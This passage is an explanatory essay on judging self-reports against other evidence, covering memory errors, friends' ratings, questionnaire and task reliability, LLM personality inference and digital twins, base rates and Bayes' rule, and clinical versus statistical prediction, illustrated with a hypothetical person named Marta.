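Memory can fail even when a person once knew the answer. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who shared the same view. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the other side. Most of the students who had favored busing changed their minds.

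The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the students who had favored busing remembered opposing it. A comparison group that had not taken part in the discussion remembered its opinions accurately. None of the students who had changed sides said the discussion had changed their position.

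The warning gave the students little to gain by lying. They seem to have reconstructed their old opinion from their new one. A person can therefore be sincere, confident and right about what she thinks today but wrong about what she thought last month. If Marta says she has *always* been at ease in company, messages from two years ago are relevant evidence against the "always," but much weaker evidence about how she feels this week.

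Misreading a question is easier to correct than misremembering. Suppose a form asks whether Marta is "often nervous in groups." She thinks of dinners with friends and truthfully answers no, but the form's author meant meetings with strangers. An examiner can discover the misreading by asking which occasions she had in mind. Someone who misread the question will usually revise her answer at once, whereas someone who misremembers will stand by it.

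### Reasons to mislead

Psychologists use the term social desirability for people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. People also have other motives for misreporting, and these can bias answers in different directions. A job applicant gains by seeming calm, while someone claiming a disability benefit may gain by seeming more anxious than she is. A patient might deny suicidal thoughts to avoid being kept in a hospital.

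An examiner should work out which false answer would help the speaker before treating a motive as grounds for doubt. If Marta tells a prospective employer that she finds meetings frightening, the fact that she wants the job is a reason to believe her. If she says she loves them, the same motive makes her answer less informative, because she would probably say so whether or not it was true.

Motives can also distort what people sincerely believe about themselves. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire points out that these distortions vary in direction and aren't always flattering. An examiner therefore can't correct for them by adjusting everyone's self-ratings down slightly.

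One response is to replace the question with a test that people find hard to fake, but such a test is not necessarily more accurate. The Implicit Association Test, for example, uses the speed at which people sort words and images to estimate racial bias. Its results agree poorly with what people say about their racial attitudes, and some researchers have interpreted this as a sign of hidden bias. Dang and colleagues cite analyses that attribute the disagreement mainly to the test, which distinguishes poorly between people. More recently, Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski have argued that self-reports are better than implicit measures for assessing psychological constructs, according to *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025).

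### When friends judge better

Friends offer another way to check a self-report. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared how well 165 volunteers, four of each volunteer's friends and up to four strangers judged the volunteers' personalities, using the volunteers' behavior as the criterion. The volunteers gave a speech about their own bodies, took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion to see who would take charge, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010).

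Vazire had predicted that who judges a trait best depends on how easily others can see it and on how good or bad it is to have. The results fit: people judged their own anxiety, which is hard for others to see, more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence, which people find hard to judge objectively in themselves.

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that some people overrated themselves on desirable traits and others underrated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relationship to the criteria. Close friends and relatives often gave *higher* ratings than people gave themselves, but they ranked people realistically, with the smartest receiving the highest ratings. Someone judging Marta's intelligence should therefore expect her friends to exaggerate it, but still prefer their opinion to hers.

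Friends have done even better in some other research. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances' ratings predicted behavior better than people's own ratings in nearly every comparison. The study included talkativeness, a trait on which Vazire found no difference. The safest reading is that people have no general advantage over their friends in predicting their own visible behavior, although they are better at reporting how they feel.

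Social anxiety is a difficult case because it is hard to see and unwelcome. In replies to comments published by the National Humanities Center, Vazire suggests that strangers and even friends have trouble detecting traits of this kind, such as insecurity, and that the people closest to someone are probably the best judges. For Marta, that might mean her sister or a partner. A colleague who sees her only in meetings knows much less. A model that has read only her work messages may be in a similar position, though how well computers judge personality is a separate question.

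### Questionnaires and behavioral tasks

Laboratory tasks agree poorly with questionnaires, and much of the disagreement comes from flaws in the tasks. Watching what a person does in a controlled test is therefore a poor way to settle doubts about their self-report.

Dang and colleagues explain why with the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a printed word. They are slower when the word GREEN appears in red than when the word RED does. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, which makes the effect easy to reproduce but makes the task bad at telling people apart. The reason is clear from the definition of reliability:

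reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

When people barely differ, even modest error makes up most of the variation in their scores. A noisy room or a bad mood can then change who scores as more impulsive.

*Large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) compared questionnaires with tasks by testing people twice. A companion paper, *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), reports that 150 people repeated the whole set of measures within four months. Average test-retest reliability was 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks.

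Low reliability limits how closely two measures can agree:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a questionnaire and a task have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.45, a perfect relationship between them would show up as a correlation of only 0.60, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. But an observed correlation of 0.20, the top of the range that Dang and colleagues report, would still correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.33. Unreliable tasks therefore account for only part of the disagreement, and Dang and colleagues note that correcting for reliability does not always raise the correlation. The review *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* concludes that the two kinds of measure capture different aspects of self-control.

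Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether questionnaires or tasks better predicted outcomes in people's lives. They gave 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks to 522 people recruited online, then used the scores to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity and mental health. On average, the questionnaires accounted for 10 percent of the differences between people in these outcomes, and the tasks for 1 percent. Unreliability cannot explain why the tasks predicted so little, because the researchers had combined task results into broader scores that were stable on retesting.

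The comparison favors questionnaires in one respect, because the outcomes were also self-reported. Someone who understates her drinking on one form may understate it on the other. Someone else may infer from her heavy drinking that she is impulsive, in which case her questionnaire answers only reflect what she knows about her drinking and don't explain it.

A study of French students in low-income schools, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, partly answers this objection. Questionnaires also did better than a behavioral task there, and the ones teachers filled in correlated most strongly with behavior and school outcomes. Researchers had expected the teachers' reports to be the worst measure.

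Recent studies have also found weak agreement between self-reports and behavior. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, the 2025 experiment with simulated heights, people who described themselves as sensation seekers did not behave more adventurously. In a 2026 study, *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, people had to suddenly stop a movement they were about to make, and their scores were largely unrelated to their questionnaire answers. The paper also cites a large preregistered study by Huang and colleagues in which behavioral measures of impulsivity were less reliable than self-reports.

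Tasks can still be useful for following one person over time. In a study that Dang and colleagues describe, moment-to-moment changes in how well people held back a response on a task predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although the task did not predict which people snacked more. If a clinic's ten-minute test rates someone as impulsive and her questionnaire does not, the test alone is a poor reason to disbelieve her. Her questionnaire is also a modest guide, since questionnaires explain only 10 percent of the differences between people.

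### Practical checks

It is usually best to start by asking about specifics. Johansson and colleagues questioned their participants in increasing detail after the experiment. If they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one of the detections the interviews revealed. Asking Marta whom she talked to at the last three gatherings she attended, and when she left, is more useful than asking "Are you anxious around people?"

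Questions about specific causes are riskier. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether the memorized words had influenced an answer, about a third of the students agreed. For one word, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced. If an examiner asks, "Did you leave because you were anxious?", the person may agree just because the explanation sounds plausible. For the same reason, it is better to ask Marta before she sees the model's rating.

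The examiner should also remove whatever the speaker could gain from a false answer. For example, Marta could fill in a questionnaire for a therapist who will never share it with her employer. If she reports much more fear there than she did at work, she probably hid some of it at work. Telling people that someone will check their answers can also discourage lying, but the busing experiment shows that it doesn't stop them from misremembering.

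Repeating a question after a few weeks, in different words, can expose careless answers and misreadings. If the answer changes, the examiner should ask what has happened in the meantime, because the change may be real. Even a consistent answer may be wrong, since people can repeat a mistake or a rehearsed lie.

Informants are most useful when the examiner chooses them to suit the claim. Colleagues can say whether Marta speaks up in meetings, but someone very close to her is more likely to know whether she dreads them. It helps to interview informants separately and ask what they have seen. If Marta's sister remembers her hiding in the kitchen at two family weddings, her memory is independent evidence. If the sister says only that Marta is "a bit shy," she may be repeating what Marta has told her.

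## Checking the model's inference

Marta can explain what she meant by "at ease," but a model's rating is only a number, so an examiner has to work out how much it reveals about one person. Personality is a good example because researchers have been predicting it from behavior for about twenty years. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) lists uses for these predictions in marketing, recommendation and detecting mental health problems.

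Most of this research describes personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, is the closest of them to Marta's social anxiety.

### Facebook Likes against friends

The best-known result comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They used the pages and products that 86,220 volunteers had "Liked" on Facebook to predict the volunteers' scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes the method, a regression that gives weight to the most useful Likes and drops the rest. The researchers split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted on the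 other nine, so no volunteer's own answers shaped the prediction about them.

The predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores. Ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at 0.49.

Both figures measure agreement with a self-report, so they don't show that the model's predictions were more accurate than friends' judgments. Vazire found that friends were more accurate than the person herself on some traits, so a friend's correct judgment could lower the friend's score. The comparison shows that Likes predict how someone will fill in a questionnaire better than a friend does. Like Sehgal and colleagues' data, it cannot show that the model is more accurate than the person.

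In the same study, Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the personality ratings predicted outcomes in people's lives, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's scores predicted these outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. In those cases, the Likes contained useful information that the self-ratings lacked.

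The model may have picked up something other than personality. A person who Likes a brewery and a political party has given fairly direct evidence about her drinking and her politics, and a personality score computed from those Likes may reflect some of that evidence. Her questionnaire asked whether she worries or enjoys parties. If it had asked how much she drinks, her answer might have been a much better predictor than the model's score. A fair test of Marta's model needs an outcome that depends on social anxiety but doesn't appear in her messages, such as how often she joins her colleagues for lunch over the next three months.

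### What later studies found

Later research found lower accuracy for models. Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, pooled 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average correlation of 0.30 with self-reports. They also pooled studies in which people judged other people, covering 24,124 individuals in 30 samples. The human judges' averages were higher on every trait, ranging from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The two sets of studies involved different people and different tasks, so they don't compare models and humans directly, as the 2015 study did. Still, the 0.56 reported in 2015 is well above what such models usually achieve. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, an earlier meta-analysis of Facebook studies, found an average of 0.34, with better results when a model also had demographic data or several kinds of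 digital record.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have since made such ratings available to anyone, because they don't need training on questionnaires first. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rate the Big Five traits of 1,000 Facebook users from each user's last 200 status updates. The ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average. Each request was made three times, and GPT-4's neuroticism ratings correlated with one another at 0.93 but with the users' own neuroticism scores at only 0.29. Getting the same result from a second run on Marta's messages would therefore be little evidence that the result is right.

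For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, both models' ratings were also further from the self-reports for men than for women. Yet the models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women. A man would therefore be misled more by comparing his rating with the midpoint of the scale than by comparing it with other men's ratings.

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could infer personality from two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users. Even after the researchers combined ratings across both models and several periods, the correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The two models' ratings agreed with each other far more closely, at 0.58 for neuroticism and 0.83 for extraversion.

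If a second model also rates Marta as anxious, its rating adds less evidence than a second friend's would. Both models would use the same messages and were probably trained on much of the same text, so they could both be wrong in the same way about how anxious people write. They could also both be detecting something real that Marta's own account leaves out, such as the impression she makes in writing. Agreement between the models cannot distinguish these possibilities, but an independent record of her behavior might.

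### From a correlation to one person

A correlation describes a whole group, but it can be turned into a rough error rate for one person. Suppose the model's ratings and people's own scores both follow bell curves, and put both on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, a score that about 84 percent of people fall below. For someone whose rating is z, with a correlation of r:

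best estimate of her own score = r × z

spread of scores around that estimate = √(1 − r²)

chance that her own score is below average = Φ(−r × z ÷ √(1 − r²))

Φ stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. At r = 0.56 and z = 1, the best estimate is 0.56, which is about the 71st percentile, although the model placed her at the 84th. The spread is 0.83, against 1 for people in general, so knowing the rating narrows the range of likely scores by about a sixth. Dividing 0.56 by 0.83 shows that the average person's score is about 0.68 standard deviations below the best estimate, and 25 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. About a quarter of the people whom this model rates one standard deviation above average are therefore below average by their own account.

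| Source of the rating | Correlation with self-report | Own score below average when the rating is 1 SD above | Own score below average when the rating is 2 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes model (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 25% | 9% |
| Facebook friends (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.49 | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on status updates | 0.29 | 38% | 27% |
| Two language models, neuroticism only (Marengo and colleagues) | 0.18 | 43% | 36% |

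A rating unrelated to the person would give 50 percent in both columns. At one standard deviation, the Likes model's well-known lead over friends means that it places only four more people in a hundred on the same side of average as their own answers. If Marta's model is about as good as the language models were at neuroticism, a rating one standard deviation above average would be close to a coin toss at predicting which side of average her own answers fall on.

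The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate across the whole range, and it may not be. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4, use Facebook users' posts to fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those users would. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very low or very high scores, the models often predicted scores close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other. A person with an unusual personality therefore has more reason than most people to distrust the model's rating of her.

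Di Cursi and colleagues also had the models answer without any posts, and found that adding a user's posts did not consistently improve the results. Anyone with access to Marta's model could run the same check. If the model produces nearly the same rating without her messages, they had little effect on it. GPT-4 did much better when it received a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that it could fill in the form as a person with given traits would, but had difficulty inferring those traits from posts.

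All this applies to traits that vary by degree. For a condition that someone either has or lacks, such as a diagnosis, the error rate also depends on how common the condition is.

### When the questionnaire is the weak link

A defender of the model could answer that some of these errors belong to the questionnaire. Unreliable measures lower a correlation, as they did with laboratory tasks, so the model may track the trait better than it tracks one day's answers. If the errors in the questionnaire are random, the correction is:

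correlation with the trait = correlation with the questionnaire ÷ √(reliability of the questionnaire)

It deliberately leaves out the model's own unreliability. Researchers who want to know how two traits relate correct for unreliability in both measures, but Marta received one particular rating, and any inconsistency in the model is part of that rating's error.

The correction is usually too small to make a weak model accurate. Marengo and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each trait, and questionnaires that short tend to be less reliable. If its reliability for neuroticism were 0.60, the correlation would rise from 0.18 to 0.23, and the share of people the model places on the wrong side of average would fall from 43 to 41 percent.

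We can use the same reasoning to test whether a model is more accurate than the questionnaire. If its errors are random, a questionnaire correlates with the trait at the square root of its reliability, which is 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80. The Likes model's correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire becomes an estimated 0.63 with the trait after correction. To be more accurate than the questionnaire, a model would have to correlate with it at more than 0.80, and so predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. None of the models described so far comes close to 0.80.

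The test fails when the errors are not random. If Marta hides her fear every time she fills in the form, her answers will be consistent, and the calculation will count that consistency as accuracy. Detecting this requires an outside criterion, which is why the comparison on life outcomes mattered more than the comparison with friends.

### Digital twins

Researchers build a "digital twin" by giving a language model detailed information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. They now commonly compare these models with people's own consistency. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants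 answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

The twins chose the participant's answer 68.85 percent of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. The claim that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves comes from dividing the first figure by the second.

Even with a ratio of 0.85, the twins were wrong on nearly a third of the answers, and random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 14 points. In a revised abstract of the paper, the best twins reach 86 percent of participants' own consistency, and those given only demographic facts reach 74 percent.

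Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well on such measures while learning little about anyone. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's stable difference from the average + noise

If nearly everyone agrees that honesty matters, a model that predicts "agree" for every participant will almost always be right, even about people it has no information on. Ahn and colleagues tested this with a baseline that predicted each person's answer from the average of everyone else's. In all four datasets they examined, the baseline was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

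They then looked only at how people differed from the average. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of that variation. Some of it is noise that no model could predict, so they turned to Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered some questions twice. There, 61 percent of the variation was stable between the two occasions. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of these differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

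This is a much harder comparison for the models than a ratio of 0.85, and closer to what matters in a dispute, because Marta disagrees with her rating about how she differs from other people. The model did pick up something real about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions among participants in one dataset, the share of variation the predictions explained fell from an already small 4.4 percent to almost zero.

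*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 sample. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

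The correlation, which was 0.145 with demographic facts alone, improved more than the closeness of the predictions did. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while one with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the second model ranks the two people correctly. Such a twin could help a researcher find out who feels less in control, even though both scores are wrong.

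Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure Peng and colleagues report. One likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same broad survey as the twins' information, and answers about work, money and family tend to be correlated, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately wrote studies on new subjects. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500, where the model recovered far more of the individual differences on questions about support for policies than on others.

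An examiner can therefore learn a lot by asking how closely a model's data relate to the claim. Two years of messages in which Marta turns down invitations are much more relevant to whether she is at ease in company than two years of messages about invoices. In Zhang and Ma (2026), *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, twins that received only the information most relevant to personality predicted people's Big Five answers nearly as well as twins that received everything.

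Zhang and Ma also found that twins made more sensible choices than people. In one vaccine scenario, roughly 45 percent of humans typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins refused it 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the time, depending on the model. If someone says she would hesitate over a vaccine and her twin accepts it, the twin's answer may reflect what the model gives for nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues report a related weakness that bears on Marta. Their twins tracked individuals less well on outcomes where one answer looked better than another. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

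Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests and may do better, but so far a newer model has not been enough by itself. In the data from Peng and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 at telling people apart. Training a model further on people's answers made its predictions vary about as much as real answers do, but Ahn and colleagues found that it then recovered less of what was specific to each person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that simulated answers can reproduce a population's answers perfectly even after someone shuffles them among the people. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its twins match public opinion even if they can't predict what any one customer thinks.

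### The problem of calibration

Introspection is a person's first-hand way of judging her own mind. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, quotes Goldman as dividing the problem of calibrating it into two parts: finding the conditions under which it is accurate enough, and finding which kinds of mental state it is accurate about.

Marta's model also depends on introspection, because it learned from people's SPIN answers, and a clinician checking those answers in an interview would rely largely on what patients described. If introspection about fear were worthless, the model would be too, so nobody can consistently use such a model to argue that people cannot tell whether they are afraid.

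A model trained on people's reports can still correct one of them. If people make occasional, unrelated mistakes on the form, such as misreading an item or answering during an unusually bad week, a rule fitted to thousands of forms averages most of these out. A prediction that contradicts one person's answers may therefore be right. But mistakes that most people share don't average out. If shame leads nearly everyone to understate their fear, the model's predictions will be too low as well. The model is therefore better at catching a mistake that only Marta makes than one that most people make.

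Spener looks to people's abilities for a check outside this circle. We explain how a sighted person finds her way home partly by supposing that she sees the street corners correctly. If her vision were badly wrong, it would be hard to explain how she gets home night after night. Spener argues that we can likewise reasonably accept a kind of introspective judgment when its accuracy helps explain an ability that relies on introspection. One lucky success doesn't count, because an ability has to be repeatable.

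In an eye test, for example, a patient says which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper, and afterward she can read road signs that she couldn't read before. The best explanation is that she judged correctly how the letters looked to her. Similarly, Marta might notice tension building during a dinner, step outside for five minutes, and come back able to enjoy the rest of the evening. If she does this regularly, she is probably good at telling when she is tense.

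Marta's skill at dinners is evidence that she can detect tension as it happens, but not that she can sum up two years of social life accurately, or that her "six out of ten" means the same from one week to the next. And she may step outside from habit, before judging how she feels. The approach works best when the ability would clearly fail if the judgment were wrong, as with the lenses.

Spener's later book, *Introspection* (2024), distinguishes introspective access, the capacity itself, from introspective methods, the ways researchers use it to gather data. Averaging feelings over months is demanding, so poor results on a form that asks Marta to do this don't show that she has poor access to what she feels at the moment. If the model's prediction contradicts her answers on the form, it is better to ask her to note how she feels at the next ten gatherings than to conclude that she doesn't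 know her own feelings.

### Reading emotions from faces

Systems that infer emotions from facial movements have a weaker basis than most personality models. Their builders often train them on photographs that other people labeled "angry" or "happy," so a high score can mean merely that the system's output matches those people's labels. The speech models that El-Tawil and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

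*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people sometimes smile when happy and scowl when angry, more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation, and a scowl can accompany several emotions or none. Someone may scowl because she is concentrating, so a model can detect the scowl correctly and still be wrong to infer anger. If she says she was only thinking hard, the image gives little reason to doubt her.

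The European Union's AI Act cites similar doubts about reliability and differences between cultures. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover pain and fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states, so an employer may still use a camera to detect drowsy drivers. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. A program that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her messages, like the one that infers Marta's anxiety, falls outside the ban.

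## Weighing the two accounts

After checking Marta's account and the model's rating separately, an examiner has to combine them. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no fact that a document can confirm, so this section starts with age and then returns to Marta.

### Base rates

A hypothetical video company has 10,000 account holders who all said at sign-up that they were adults, but 5 percent of them are minors. Its model estimates age from viewing habits. The model correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 4 percent of the adults.

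The model therefore flags 450 of the 500 minors and 380 of the 9,500 adults. About 54 percent of the flagged accounts belong to minors, a share called the model's positive predictive value. It is far below 90 percent because adults outnumber minors by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among adults produces many false flags.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of account holders who are minors. If only 1 percent were minors, the same model would flag 90 minors and 396 adults, and only about 19 percent of its flags would be right. If the company tested the model on equal numbers of minors and adults, it could truthfully report that 96 percent of the flags were right. Readers need to know how common minors were in the test group to interpret such a figure.

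Bayes' rule gives the general method:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (share of minors who produce the evidence ÷ share of adults who produce it)

Statisticians call the part in parentheses the likelihood ratio. For a flag it is 90 ÷ 4, or 22.5. The odds that an account belongs to a minor start at 1 to 19 and rise to 22.5 to 19, which is a probability of the same 54 percent.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change someone's mind. Sehgal and colleagues tested a depression rule whose flags raised the chance of a high score from 25 to 34 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so a flag should change a doctor's opinion only a little.

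### Asking again and asking for proof

The 54 percent already reflects the account holder's statement that she is an adult, because everyone in the group made that statement and the 5 percent is the share of them for whom it was false. Using the statement again as evidence against the 54 percent would count it twice.

Suppose the company asks the 830 flagged holders again whether they are adults. Of the minors, 96 percent repeat the lie, and all but two of the adults say yes. The company then asks all of them for an identity document. Eighty percent of the adults send a valid one, and 2 percent of the minors pass the check with a borrowed or forged one.

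| What the company knows | Minors | Adults | Share who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder said "adult" at sign-up | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Model also flagged the account | 450 | 380 | 54% |
| Flagged, and holder said "adult" again | 432 | 378 | 53% |
| Flagged, and holder now said "under age" | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Flagged, and holder sent an accepted document | 9 | 304 | 3% |
| Flagged, and holder sent no accepted document | 441 | 76 | 85% |

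Repeating the claim to be an adult barely changes the estimate, because liars and truth-tellers repeat it almost equally often. Admitting to being a minor is much more informative, but few people do it. An accepted proof-of-age document practically settles the question, because adults can usually produce one and minors usually can't.

A missing document is weaker evidence. About one in seven people who don't send one are adults, who may have no passport or may not want to give a video company a copy. Real age-check systems have the same problem. A 54 percent chance is a good reason to ask for a document but not to close an account, since closing every flagged account would shut out 380 adults.

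Marta's audience also matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. The ratio is close to 1 at a job interview, where calm and anxious applicants give the same answer, and much further from 1 when she confides in her sister.

### Traits that vary by degree

Social anxiety comes in degrees, so the examiner has to average the two accounts. If their errors are unrelated, each account deserves weight in proportion to:

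r ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the account's correlation with the trait. Suppose that what people tell their sisters correlates at 0.7 with how anxious they are, and that the model's ratings correlate at 0.3. The weights come to 1.37 and 0.33, so Marta's word counts about four times as much as the rating. If she describes herself as one standard deviation less anxious than average and the model rates her one standard deviation more anxious, the best estimate is that she is about half a standard deviation less anxious than average. (This allows for the fact that both accounts are imperfect, which pulls the estimate toward the average.)

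At a job interview, Marta's answer might correlate with the truth at only 0.3. The two accounts would then cancel out, and the best estimate would be that she is about average. Doubt about her sincerity is a reason to give her word less weight, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

### Formulas and professional judgment

An examiner could also skip the arithmetic and form an overall impression. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical prediction, in which a professional considers the information and makes a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula or table combines the information. He found about 20 studies, on outcomes such as success in school, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the professionals or better.

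Even crude formulas did well. In a parole study from the 1920s, the formula counted how many of 21 favorable factors a prisoner had. Psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing, against many objections, that choosing between the two methods was a real problem that needed thorough study. William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Statistical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. Professionals did relatively worse when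 the information included an interview, although many people would expect an interview to help them.

These studies compared formulas with professionals, not with the people the predictions were about, so they don't show that a formula can predict Marta's behavior better than she can. They are a warning to the examiner, who is in the professional's position. People tend to be good at gathering relevant information but worse at combining it, so it is often best to make the self-report one of the formula's inputs. For example, a lender could record whether applicants expect a raise, check how well those expectations predicted repayment across several thousand loans, and weight them accordingly.

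### The broken leg

A formula can't account for a fact that its builders left out. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the builders may not have had any cases in their sample. We can still be confident about the exception, because we know how much a broken leg limits movement and how much movement a trip to the movies takes.

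A person often knows of an exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, that a model's prediction about her doesn't take into account. But people also tend to see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula correctly predicts whether 800 of 1,000 borrowers will repay. One loan officer overrides it in 20 cases and is right in 18, which raises the number of correct predictions to 816. Another overrides it in 200 cases and is right in 70. This officer has some skill at spotting the formula's errors, since it was wrong in 35 percent of the cases chosen and only 20 percent overall. But the officer also reversed 130 correct predictions, so the total falls to 740.

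Reversing a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if predictions in cases like this one are wrong more than half the time. If a headache triples the professor's chance of staying home, from 10 to 30 percent, he will still go seven times out of ten. A much weaker reason could justify reversing a flag on an account, because 46 percent of those flags are already wrong.

Professionals in studies have behaved more like the second loan officer. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians free to override a formula changed more correct conclusions than incorrect ones. They suggested that clinicians who overrode it less often might gain an advantage, but noted that nobody had tested this adequately.

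Private information should override a prediction when it has a strong, well-understood effect on the outcome and someone can check it or, failing that, the person would be unlikely to claim it falsely. It must also set the person apart from the people in the model's records. A smoker might say that this time is different because she is expecting a baby. The model's data about her may not include the baby, but many of the ten thousand smokers in its records probably had a baby on the way or some equally good reason to quit, and the share who succeeded already includes them. Her reason may still improve her chances, but by less than she thinks.

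Some private facts discredit a prediction without supporting the opposite conclusion. Marta's messages to her frightened relative, for example, could explain the anxious wording that the model picked up, but they don't show that she is at ease in company. The examiner then has to judge as if there were no rating, relying mostly on Marta's own account and how common social anxiety is. Philosophers call this kind of fact an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence for a conclusion, whereas the broken leg is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the conclusion is false.

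Who needs to give an explanation depends on the claim. Under Doyle's rule, anyone who contradicts a sincere report of a present mental state has to explain why. But if Marta says she will repay a loan, and a model with a good record predicts that she won't, she needs to explain why her case is unusual.

### Deferring to the better source

Some philosophers think that when a person recognizes an authority as a better source on a question than she is, the authority's judgment should replace her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski defends this view, called preemption, drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On the rival total evidence view, the authority's judgment is a strong reason that the person adds to those she already has.

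*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems. The main argument for preemption is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its verdict risks making you less accurate.

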